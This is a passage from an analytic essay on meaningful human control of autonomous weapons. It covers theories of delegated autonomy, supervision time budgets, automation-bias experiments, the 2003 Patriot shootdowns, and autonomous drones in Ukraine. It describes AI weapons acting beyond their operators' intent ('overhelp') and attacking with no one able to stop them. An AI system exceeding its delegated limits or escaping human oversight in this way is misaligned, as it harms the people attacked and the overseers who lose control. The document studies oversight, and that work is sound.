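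None of these public texts requires an institution to follow a particular autonomous weapon while it searches for a target. They do require a little oversight over the course of a mission, in that the Pentagon must monitor its weapons in service and Congress receives yearly reports. Classified orders might add requirements in some countries.

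## Controlling a weapon's goals and controlling its means

Most existing rules on autonomous weapons concern what people decide before release, such as the type of target, the search area and the time limit. An officer who decides these gives the weapon a goal and lets its software work out how to reach it. Verdiesen argues that this leaves the weapon's actions uncontrolled. Her argument relies on a theory of autonomy that the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone developed for software agents.

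### Three kinds of autonomy

In *From Automaticity to Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2003) define autonomy as a relation between an agent, a goal and a second agent, so it makes little sense to call a drone autonomous without saying about what and with respect to whom. A drone that works out its own route to coordinates its operator entered is autonomous with respect to the operator about the route, but not about the destination.

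Verdiesen takes three kinds of autonomy from this theory:

- **Executive autonomy:** the agent chooses the means to a goal that someone else has set.
- **Goal autonomy:** the agent sets its own goals.
- **Social autonomy:** the agent can carry out its goals by itself, without other agents.

She holds that even a fully autonomous weapon has at most executive autonomy, because people set its goals and it does not decide whether it is deployed. Her claim covers only weapons that could exist within about 15 years and excludes artificial general intelligence.

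Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, reserves the complete form of autonomy for agents with goals of their own. By that standard, a "fully autonomous" weapon has only executive autonomy, meaning that it chooses the means to goals that are not its own. Those means include the particular people and vehicles it attacks. Verdiesen therefore concludes that nobody controls such a weapon's specific actions after release, and she leaves block 5 of her framework empty.

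Executive autonomy alone does not rule out control after release. A taxi driver chooses the route to the passenger's address, but the passenger can still say "turn left here" or ask to get out. Castelfranchi also points out that one agent can be autonomous from another in one context and not in another. A drone might choose its own targets while an enemy jams its radio and accept orders again when the link returns. The Dutch definition rules out control after release because it includes a clause under which nobody can stop an attack. That clause concerns contact between the officer and the weapon and has little to do with who set the goal.

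People can control a system's goals without directing how it pursues them, as a scale from a US Defense Department roadmap for unmanned vehicles shows. Omicini (2018) reproduces the scale in *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*. At the scale's highest level, "fully autonomous", people give the system goals and the system turns them into tasks without further interaction. But a person could still step in during an emergency or change the goals, perhaps after a long delay.

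Social autonomy comes closer to describing a drone that carries on after its link fails, since the drone needs no help to finish its task. But a drone that needs no help could still obey a recall. A drone could also depend on people other than its officer. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, treat an agent as dependent if it relies on others for a resource it needs, so a drone that navigates by satellite depends on whoever runs the satellites.

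### What a person delegates along with a goal

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a 1999 symposium paper by Falcone and Castelfranchi, explains more clearly what the officer delegates. It describes a delegated task as a pair (α, g), where α is an action and g is its intended result. In closed delegation, a person specifies the whole task and the agent only carries it out. In open delegation, the person specifies less, sometimes only g, and the agent has to find α. The order "Fly to this point and release one bomb at two o'clock" is nearly closed, while "protect these soldiers until noon" is open.

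They assume that anyone who delegates a goal also delegates at least one action that achieves it, even without knowing which action that will be. So an officer who orders a drone to protect soldiers cannot claim to have delegated the protection but not the killing. This assumption helps assign responsibility, but it gives the officer no extra power over whom the drone kills.

The 1999 paper also uses "executive autonomy" more narrowly, for the freedom to carry out a plan that someone else has fully specified. It calls the freedom to choose the plan "planning autonomy". These terms are more useful for weapons than Verdiesen's broader use, which puts both kinds under one label. A bomb that steers itself to fixed coordinates would have executive autonomy, while a drone that searches for people to attack would have planning autonomy.

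People delegate openly, leaving the agent to choose the means, partly because they cannot react fast enough or lack local, up-to-date knowledge, such as who will be at a particular spot at a particular time. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the more an agent works out for itself, the more likely its solution is to differ from what the person expected. It may also do more than the person asked, which they call "overhelp". For example, a drone guarding soldiers might attack armed men it detected five kilometres away because they could reach the road the next day. It would be pursuing the officer's goal by means that the officer would probably have refused.

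### Watching, stopping and directing

"Control during operation" can refer to at least three abilities: watching what a weapon does as it operates, stopping an attack or the rest of the flight, and choosing some of the weapon's means. An operator might choose the means by telling the weapon to approach from the north or to use a smaller missile.

An officer can have one of these abilities without the others. An officer with a one-way video feed can see a drone attack the wrong person but cannot stop it, and one with a recall button but no video does not know when to use it. For this reason, Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, regards the powers to review and to intervene as inseparable.

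Herrmann writes about AI in general and uses a self-parking car as the main example. If a group of small children approaches, the driver can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, the driver can take over the steering for a while, or leave the steering to the car but make it turn farther from the tree this time. After each of these temporary interventions the car resumes parking, whereas an emergency stop would end the process.

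The word "control" adds to the confusion because Falcone and Castelfranchi use it for checking whether an action has succeeded, which is closer to monitoring the action than to directing it. The person who delegates a task can keep this check, give it to a third party, leave it to the agent or drop it. For example, a force leaves the check to the agent when it relies on a drone's own sensors to confirm a hit, and gives it to a third party when it asks a separate team of analysts to study the damage. Neither arrangement lets anyone influence the attack.

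### A drone guarding soldiers on a road

In Verdiesen's road-clearing scenario, the drone guarding the soldiers carries air-to-ground missiles, and its software recognises faces, weapons and explosives. Its programming keeps it away from a restricted zone and a place where an enemy could interfere with its electronics, and it can attack a threat in several ways. It detects movement behind a large rock near a narrow part of the road, 300 metres from the soldiers.

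The drone or its users have to settle at least five things, and who settles them depends on the arrangement.

| Choice | An officer directs the drone | The drone acts and an officer can stop it | The drone acts without contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route | Officer | Drone, within limits that staff set; the officer can recall it | Drone, within the same limits |
| Whom to track | Officer | Drone | Drone |
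| What counts as a threat | Officer, looking at the scene | Staff write the criteria and the software applies them; the officer can veto an attack | Staff write the criteria and the software applies them |
| When to fire | Officer | Drone, unless the officer stops it in time | Drone |
| With what | Officer | Drone, from the options that staff loaded | Drone, from the same options |

An officer who could only watch would be in the same position as in the last column, except that they could warn the soldiers. None of the three arrangements gives the drone goal autonomy, which would let it abandon the soldiers for a task it chose itself.

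Suppose the drone's camera shows someone crouching behind the rock with a long object that could be a rifle or a shovel. An officer who can only stop the drone must either let it fire or leave the soldiers exposed, while one who can direct it can send it round the rock for another look. Pausing works well for a parking car because a stationary car is unlikely to hurt anyone, but here both firing and holding fire could get people killed, so the ability to direct the drone is much more useful than a veto alone. If the attack could easily wait a day, a veto would provide most of the benefit.

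The third row of the table contains two different choices. In every arrangement, staff decide in advance what counts as a threat. Somebody or something then has to judge whether the person behind the rock fits that description, and in the last column the software alone makes that judgment.

### Where goals end and means begin

In a military operation, each means becomes the goal of the next step down, so there are many lines between goals and means. The claim that people set the goals and the weapon chooses only the means depends on there being one clear line.

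| Who or what | Goal | Means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government | Keep the supply road open | Clear it of explosives |
| Commander | Clear the road | Send soldiers and protect them |
| Officer | Protect the soldiers | Have a drone attack anyone who threatens them |
| Drone | Attack anyone who threatens them | Fire a missile at the person behind the rock |
| Missile | Hit the person behind the rock | Adjust its fins |

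Choosing the person behind the rock is a means for the drone but a goal for the missile. The theory allows for this, since Castelfranchi describes "instrumental goals", which an agent creates through planning as means to some higher goal. A drone that picks a target has therefore set a goal in one sense, though not its highest goal. Verdiesen's example of the goal μ, a drone's travel route, raises the same difficulty because the route is a means of reaching the destination.

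This weakens the claim that a weapon has "at most executive autonomy". The claim is true of a missile that steers towards a truck its operator has seen. It would also be true of an imaginary system that was ordered only to defeat the enemy's army and chose which towns to attack. Someone else set the goal in both cases, so the label does not establish whether people have enough control.

It would be more useful to say how far human choices extend from the general goal to the detailed means. For the people who might be attacked, the most important choice is which particular person or object to target. The American directive draws its line close to this choice, since it classes a weapon as autonomous if the operator has picked only a type of target. More detailed choices can still matter, because the size of the missile affects who else dies, but a person who has chosen the target has usually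 looked at where the missile will land.

### Limits set in advance

An officer can name a goal and also limit how a drone pursues it, without steering every movement. Before take-off, the restricted zone in the road scenario partly determines the drone's route, a list of permitted missiles partly determines its choice of weapon, and a threshold for facial recognition partly determines its choice of target. These limits apply during the flight even without radio contact.

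Such limits can rule out most potential targets. Suppose 60 people will pass within two kilometres of the soldiers during the day, but only three will come within 300 metres while the drone is overhead. By restricting attacks to the smaller area, the officer reduces the number of people the drone could attack from 60 to three, but does not choose among those three. If the limits left only one possible target, the officer would in effect have chosen it. This is the only case in which Amoroso and Tamburrini accept an attack without further human involvement.

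Limits on a weapon are weakest where delegation is most useful, because an officer who sends a drone to find out who is behind a rock cannot write a rule that covers everyone who might be there. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish between a condition that the person specifies and one that the agent has to interpret. A specified condition, such as "Fire if someone within 300 metres is carrying a rifle", is fairly predictable, but it misses a fighter with a hidden detonator and includes a shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves. "Fire if there is a threat" could cover both cases correctly, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the software. The ICRC's proposed limits avoid much of this problem by keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians, but they would also rule out many of the tasks armed forces want these weapons to do.

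*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent is autonomous if nobody retains authority over its behaviour, regardless of who set its goals. A self-driving car is merely carrying out a delegated task when its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. But if its maker wrote its goals and kept no authority over how it pursued them, the car is autonomous. By this test, giving a drone its goal before take-off would not be enough to keep it under someone's authority.

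When an enemy jams a drone, though, its officer still has the authority to give it orders but has no way to deliver them. The test therefore helps with oversight in flight only if "authority" includes a practical means of using it. Otherwise, it is more useful after an attack, when a court wants to know who was in charge.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio, who later helped devise the nine-block framework, published a rival account of control with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. Their account does not require a person to steer the system or even be in contact with it. Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that the account builds on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it results from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons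 for and against the action.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control over a system. The **tracking** condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The **tracing** condition requires at least one person involved in its design or use to have a proper technical and moral understanding of the system, so that others can trace its actions back to that person.

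One way to test for tracking is to change the facts and see whether the drone's behaviour changes as it should. The person behind the rock might be a fighter aiming a rocket launcher, a fighter who has dropped the launcher and raised both hands, or a child looking for a goat. The people who sent the drone have reason to want an attack only in the first case. If the drone would fire only in that case, it tracks their reasons in this respect. If it would fire in all three, it fails the test, even if the person who was really there was the armed fighter and the attack was lawful.

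Tracing concerns the people. Suppose the programmers know that the software sometimes mistakes shovels for rifles but know nothing about the road, while the officer knows that farmers dig beside the road but not that the software has this weakness. Neither has both of the facts needed to foresee the mistake, so it is doubtful whether the drone meets the condition. A briefing before the flight could fix this without any change to the drone.

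The account explains why a person operating a weapon may not be in control of it. The pilot Ekelhof describes, who pressed a switch over a target hidden by cloud, was in contact with the weapon until its release but could not respond to anything happening on the ground.

### Whether tracking makes contact unnecessary

In principle, a weapon could meet both conditions without anyone approving or watching each attack. Liu and Xu likewise interpret meaningful human control as keeping people responsible even when no operator has direct and constant control.

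But a machine can respond only to reasons that reach it. Engineers and staff can build in some of them before the flight, such as the rule against attacking people who surrender. Others arise later. If the opposing group agreed to a ceasefire twenty minutes after take-off, everyone in the force would have a strong reason not to attack, but the drone's sensors would detect no change. Without a data link, the drone would go on attacking fighters, so it would no longer track the reasons of the people who sent it.

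The tracking condition therefore requires contact whenever something important could change beyond the range of the weapon's sensors. This is unlikely to matter for a missile that flies for a few seconds, but it probably matters for a drone that guards a road all morning, even if the drone's software recognises people perfectly.

In later work with Giulio Mecacci, Santoni de Sio arranged human reasons by their distance from a system's behaviour. An operator's intention to do something now is close to it, while the norms of a whole society are far away. This ordering fits the ladder of goals quite well. A drone without contact may be able to follow distant reasons that people turned into software months earlier, but it cannot follow an officer's present intention because it has no way to learn it.

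Tracking is also hard to verify. Testers could show the drone thousands of scenes and still leave out the one it meets on the road. Liu and Xu describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can apply directly, so engineers still have to translate it into requirements. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to do this in 2023 by turning the two conditions into properties for designers to aim for. According to Verdiesen, they also concluded that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

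### Umbrello's two levels

In 2021, Steven Umbrello tried to connect this philosophical account with military planning. He describes control over autonomous weapons at two "levels of abstraction", which are ways of describing a system that include some features and leave out others. One level is military planning, where commanders and their staff choose objectives, targets and limits. The other is design, where engineers try to build a weapon that meets the tracking and tracing conditions. In Verdiesen's summary, different agents have different degrees of control at each level over the decision to deploy the weapon. Umbrello argues that even full autonomy need not be a problem if people have control at both levels.

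Asking who controls each of a weapon's goals is more useful than asking whether one operator controls one machine. Planners control the broader goals, and engineers influence how the software handles the narrower ones. If a drone were protecting soldiers on a road, for example, planners would decide that the soldiers needed protection and where the drone could fly, while engineers would have made sure that it could distinguish a launcher from a shovel.

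But almost all of this work happens before take-off. Once the drone is in the air, the proposal depends on how well its software tracks human reasons, so a ceasefire would cause the same difficulty as before. Umbrello's two levels remove the need to control each action only if planners can foresee what will matter during the flight and engineers have built a weapon that responds to it.

### What critics answer

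Verdiesen does not think that meaningful human control is enough. She objects that different fields understand control differently and that the literature on weapons offers no consistent, usable concept. She adds that engineers and soldiers normally take control to include the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has once an autonomous weapon is on its way.

The last objection does not apply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which they designed so that control would not always require such a capacity. Her case for adding institutions is stronger. Tracing can identify an officer who understood the drone and was responsible for it, but it does not provide a court or inspectorate to question that officer, so a weapon could meet both conditions in a country where nobody ever investigated an attack.

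Liu and Xu would let AI act alone in routine, low-risk tasks and would require human supervision where the risk is moderate. In high-risk operations, which for them include deploying autonomous weapons, they want people to make the final decision and AI to serve only as a support tool. This last requirement is hard to reconcile with weapons that select their own targets, unless the decision to launch counts as the final one.

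Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument from moral agency also applies here. A drone that tracked human reasons perfectly would spare the child and the surrendering fighter, but no person would have decided that the man with the launcher should die. On their view, a person needs to make that decision, and better software could not remove that need. Someone who thinks the purpose of control is to prevent wrongful deaths may find nothing missing.

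## Whether people can supervise a weapon in operation

If a ceasefire begins while a drone is in the air, the drone will go on attacking unless somebody can command it to stop. That person has to notice that an attack has begun, understand what the drone is attacking, decide whether to intervene and send a command that arrives in time. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers of AI in general can intervene only if they recognise when to act and have the power to do so.

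### How long a supervisor has

Suppose the patrol drone selects a truck 300 metres away and flies toward it at 30 metres per second. It will hit the truck in ten seconds unless the officer stops it, an arrangement Amoroso and Tamburrini call L4. The times below are assumptions for an alert officer who is already looking at the right screen.

| Step | Time it takes | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- |
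| Notice that the drone has begun an attack | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Understand what is in the picture | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Decide whether to stop the attack | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Send the command and turn the drone away | 1 second | 1 second |

The officer has one second to spare. If the link adds a two-second delay, or the officer needs six seconds to make sense of the picture, the command arrives too late.

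One person watching ten drones has a much harder job. If they look at each drone's screen for two seconds in turn, a full round takes 20 seconds. Two in five attacks would begin and end while they were looking at other screens. They could stop at most three in 20 attacks, because the attack would have to begin while they were looking at that drone's screen or less than a second before they turned to it.

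An alarm that showed which drone was attacking would help a lot. If each drone attacked about once every ten minutes, at random times, only about one attack in eight would begin while the officer was still dealing with another. But weapons in a group often attack together. If all ten drones dived at once, the officer would have time to examine only one target, and the other nine attacks would go ahead.

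A longer approach gives the officer more time, since a drone that starts its attack from 2,000 metres takes 67 seconds to arrive. But at that distance the truck would be less than a sixth as wide on the screen as at 300 metres, so the officer might spend much of the extra time waiting for a better view.

### The Patriot cases of 2003

More time does not always prevent a mistake. On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, states that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. That is six times as long as the officer in the example had.

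The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for these missiles covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could match them. The aircraft also did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. Its identification equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the crew did not know about.

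The battery had few ways to discover the error. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it lacked a full picture of the aircraft in the area. It also had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had focused more on recognising general types of threat than on false alarms. The crew followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

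The crew noticed the track and had full power to hold fire, but they misunderstood what they were seeing. Another minute might have helped because the computer would have corrected itself, but a working connection to headquarters would have given the crew a reason to doubt the computer. The crew also launched the missile themselves. If the battery had been set to fire automatically, a crew that trusted the same symbol would have had even less reason to intervene.

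Eleven days later, two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). The RAF inquiry covered only the Tornado, and the causes it found may not all apply to the F-18.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct information from a machine. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Letting a supervisor override a weapon would therefore not always lead to better decisions.

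### Experiments on trust in automated advice

Researchers call relying too much on an automated system "automation bias" and rejecting its advice without good reason "algorithm aversion". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or under and had some university education.

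Each participant saw ten aircraft and had to say whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had a guide to three features of the wings and tail, but they could see only part of each aircraft and had only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which could be right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

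In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets would follow it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, according to the study's statistical model. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

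Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is hard to interpret because the study counts anyone who kept their answer after correct advice as having rejected it. The number of rounds counted suggests that this includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI.

The more serious limitation, which Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they fail to act when a machine gives no warning. Failing to act is the main danger for someone supervising a weapon that attacks by itself, because software that mistakes a farm truck for a rocket carrier will not usually flag the mistake.

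An earlier experiment found much more trust in AI. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran simulated drone strikes with 135 people. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

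When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than guessing. They were more likely to reverse an answer they had been unsure of. In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants again reversed most of the answers the robot disputed.

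Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real military procedures, and their 58.3 per cent covers only cases of disagreement, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for the cadets. The tasks also differed. In the easier rounds, cadets could check the AI's advice against the picture and the guide, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. The results fit the idea that people trust machines most when they cannot check them. An officer looking at blurred video of a truck at dusk might be closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

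### Software that recommends targets

In these experiments, a machine gave advice and a person made the final choice. This resembles the work of analysts who use software to find targets. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that such software may produce results faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

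Kahn and colleagues describe how much faster targeting has become. Using Maven, the American targeting system, a unit of 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the US military reportedly used Maven to give commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Faster targeting with fewer people may be possible without more errors, but far fewer people now see each target before an attack, so fewer have a chance to object.

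Work pressure can have a similar effect on one person. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical fighter pilot who supervises a drone in combat and receives a list of possible targets from it. In the rush, the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft on the list.

Findings about how people handle a system's advice may understate the difficulty of supervising autonomous weapons, because an unread recommendation harms nobody, whereas a drone at L4 attacks even if the officer is looking elsewhere. They also provide little evidence about bad orders. Kahn and colleagues note that if an armed force tells its staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, the organisation is at fault, not the operator's psychology.

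### Drones and lost links in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best recent evidence about whether operators can stay in contact with their weapons. Both sides jam radio signals heavily, which often cuts a drone off from its pilot just before it reaches a target. Developers have responded with software that lets the drone finish the attack without the pilot.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack near the Russian border. A Ukrainian pilot and navigator used a drone called a Bumblebee to attack a building where they believed Russian drone operators were hiding. They compared the picture with a map, agreed on the target and released the drone from their control. It lost its connection on the way down and hit the building anyway. Another drone filmed the impact, so Ukrainian soldiers could watch it, but they could not have stopped the attack.

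The newspaper also watched a test of Underdog, a module that NORDA Dynamics makes for other manufacturers' drones. The test pilot locked an unarmed drone onto a moving car, took his hands off the controls and let it dive. Just before it reached the windscreen, he took over again and steered it away. He did the same on a second dive. The test took place in daylight with an unobstructed view and a working link.

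A pilot can recall such a drone while the link lasts, but armed forces want the software mainly for when the link fails. The first Underdog modules could complete an attack from 400 metres away, and by summer 2025 the distance had grown to 2,000 metres. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year. According to The New York Times, drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

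A drone that uses machine vision to lock onto a target its pilot has picked is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, wrote that such drones could follow a target after losing contact with the pilot but still needed people to tell targets apart. Once contact is lost, the drone is in effect a guided missile that the pilot cannot call back.

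Some newer drones fly without any contact with an operator. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that drones of this type carried a camera and a small computer but no antenna for contact with an operator. This one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The investigation was based on the findings of Ukrainian experts and officials who examined the wreckage.

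The investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and that its software was meant to choose the final target there. According to The Insider, the software could recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target. Nobody could have supervised the drone, because its makers had left out the means to do so. Verdiesen's simulation assumes that nobody can communicate with a surveillance drone in flight, which is evidently realistic for some weapons.

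A supervisor might not have saved anyone, because the operators had apparently chosen a civilian petrol station as the destination and might have let the attack continue. Supervision can correct a weapon that departs from its users' lawful intentions, but it does little when the users intend an unlawful attack.

Ukraine may also have used drones without supervision. A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has described a 2024 test near Chasiv Yar in which ten drones cut their own communications link, searched for targets and attacked without human involvement. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially does not field such systems. Nobody had been watching the attack through the drones' cameras. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukrainian forces later sent piloted drones to see what it had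 hit and concluded that it had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

The closest real counterpart to the patrol drone may be the Hornet, which Ukrainian units use against Russian convoys. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that nine of 13 filmed strikes were more than 80 kilometres from the front line. An expert at the Institute for the Study of War said the Hornet can select its own target once it is in Russian-held territory.

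Ukrainian interceptor drones, which hunt Russian attack drones in the air, are easier to supervise. Some can fly to the interception point and lock on by themselves, but a person picks the target, orders the strike and can cancel it at any time, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The interceptors also work mostly over territory their own side controls, where it is easier to keep a communications link. One manufacturer, SkyFall, reports dozens of AI-assisted strikes among thousands of interceptions. DroneXL (2026) describes a demonstration in which the software detected a decoy long before the pilot could have.

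Better links can also keep a drone in contact far behind the front. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, Russian developers began fitting many drones with Starlink satellite terminals in late 2025 and early 2026, which extended the distance at which pilots could fly them. However, an extra aerial adds cost and weight, and the enemy can jam its signal or the network's owner can switch off the service.

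### Training, design and fewer weapons

People who think supervision can work propose changing the conditions in which operators supervise. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) study accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and American air defences, and recommend better training, design and procedures.

The West Point experiment is the most direct evidence that training helps. The cadets, who all learn about military decision-making and AI, followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and skill at the task. But the experiment did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so it cannot show that training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had answered it three years earlier.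 Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study showed a path forward, but that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

A little knowledge of AI might even make people worse at supervising a weapon. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew somewhat more tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. A one-day course could therefore leave operators more confident in a weapon without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

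Research on other professions is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies of automation bias and found that the bias was absent or much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real jobs. Many of the studies that found a strong effect had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, which gave them little reason to check the machine's answers.

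Soldiers have a stronger incentive to get it right, but a consistently accurate system may make them less careful. According to a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people over-rely on such a system more often than on one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has watched a drone make 200 correct choices may barely check the next one. Armed forces could respond by including false alarms in exercises, since the Patriot crews had too little practice with them.

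Better interfaces could help officers check a target for themselves. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs encourage people to verify a system's output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For example, a drone's screen might show the truck and ask the officer what they see before revealing the software's label. This would suit an officer who has a minute to decide, but it would take up most of the time if they had only ten seconds.

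Designers can also give the officer more time. If the patrol drone circled for 30 seconds after selecting a truck, the officer would have 40 seconds instead of 10. The truck might escape, and the enemy would have longer to shoot down the drone, but for a slow vehicle on a long road these risks may be acceptable.

Assigning fewer weapons to each person would also help. Under the same assumptions as before, if an officer had an alarm and supervised two drones instead of ten, about one attack in 67 would begin while the officer was busy with the other drone. Where a force can't spare more officers, software could prevent each drone from starting its dive until the officer has finished with the previous one. But this would remove most of the advantage of a swarm, which is that its drones can attack together.

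Some of the most useful measures do not depend on the supervisor. After the Tornado was lost, the RAF's reviewers recommended that every aircraft check its identification signal with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warn the crew whenever the identification equipment failed. Either measure might have saved the aircraft even if the Patriot crew had kept trusting their computer.

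### Where supervision is feasible

Supervision is most realistic when a force has a reliable link, sends out few weapons at a time and has time to wait. A single drone guarding a road against fighters without jammers comes close to meeting these conditions. Supervision is least realistic on a front like Ukraine's, where jamming is a major reason for using weapons that can finish an attack alone.

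| Weapon and setting | Time to stop a wrong attack | Link | What a supervisor can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gun defending a ship from missiles | Less than 7 seconds | Crew are on board | Switch it off beforehand or after a wrong shot, but rarely judge a single shot |
| Patriot-type battery | About a minute in the Tornado case | Crew are on site, but may lose contact with headquarters | Prevent a wrong launch, given independent information and practice with false alarms |
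| One patrol drone, no jamming | 10 seconds, or 40 if it circles first | Usually works | Stop many wrong attacks if it circles, few if it does not |
| Ten patrol drones attacking together | 10 seconds for all of them | Usually works | Check about one target unless the drones take turns |
| Drone that locks onto a target its pilot has picked | 13 seconds from 400 metres, 67 from 2,000 | Often fails near the target | Choose the target, and call off the attack only while the link lasts |
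| Drone without an antenna | None | None | Nothing after launch |

The times for drones assume a speed of 30 metres per second and will be shorter for faster models. The judgements about what a supervisor can do are estimates, because none of the experiments tested people who were watching an armed weapon and could abort its attack.

For drones that can lock on to a target, commanders can set a maximum distance from the target at which the pilot may hand over control. With a limit of 400 metres, the pilot would be out of contact with the drone for at most about 13 seconds, which is too short for most passers-by to reach the target without the pilot having seen them. The limit would also prevent some attacks, because a strong jammer beside the target may cut the link well before the drone gets that close.

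## Whether checks before and after a mission can replace contact during it

Nobody can supervise a drone without an antenna once it has taken off, so any oversight has to come before the flight, after it, or from equipment on the drone itself. The nine-block framework relies on the Glass Box method for checks before and after the flight.

### How the Glass Box method works

Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) designed the method in *Governance by Glass-Box* for AI systems whose inner workings people cannot inspect or understand. They point out that human and corporate decisions can be just as opaque, and that society manages this with audits, contracts and monitoring. Their method likewise checks only a system's inputs and outputs, not how it reaches a decision.

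The work has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people turn a value into norms and then into requirements that someone can test. In the observation stage, they compare the system's behaviour with those requirements. The main example is software that decides on mortgages:

1. **Value.** The bank wants its decisions to be fair. This could mean fair between the bank and a customer, fair between customers, or consistent over time.
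2. **Norm.** For fairness between bank and customer, the bank must not refuse a loan as unaffordable if the monthly payments are below 30 per cent of the customer's expected income.
3. **Requirement.** When the input shows payments below 30 per cent, the output must not be a refusal on that ground.
4. **Observation.** A person or a program compares applications with decisions.
5. **Result.** Meeting the requirement counts as following the norm, which counts as being fair to the customer in this respect.

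The "counts as" links have the form "X counts as Y in context C". They connect the result of a simple test to the value, but only in the stated context, so a bank in another country may need different links. "For the sake of" links record why each requirement exists. This lets critics see what the bank means by fairness and dispute the 30 per cent figure. But the software could still pass every test and be unfair in some way that nobody wrote down.

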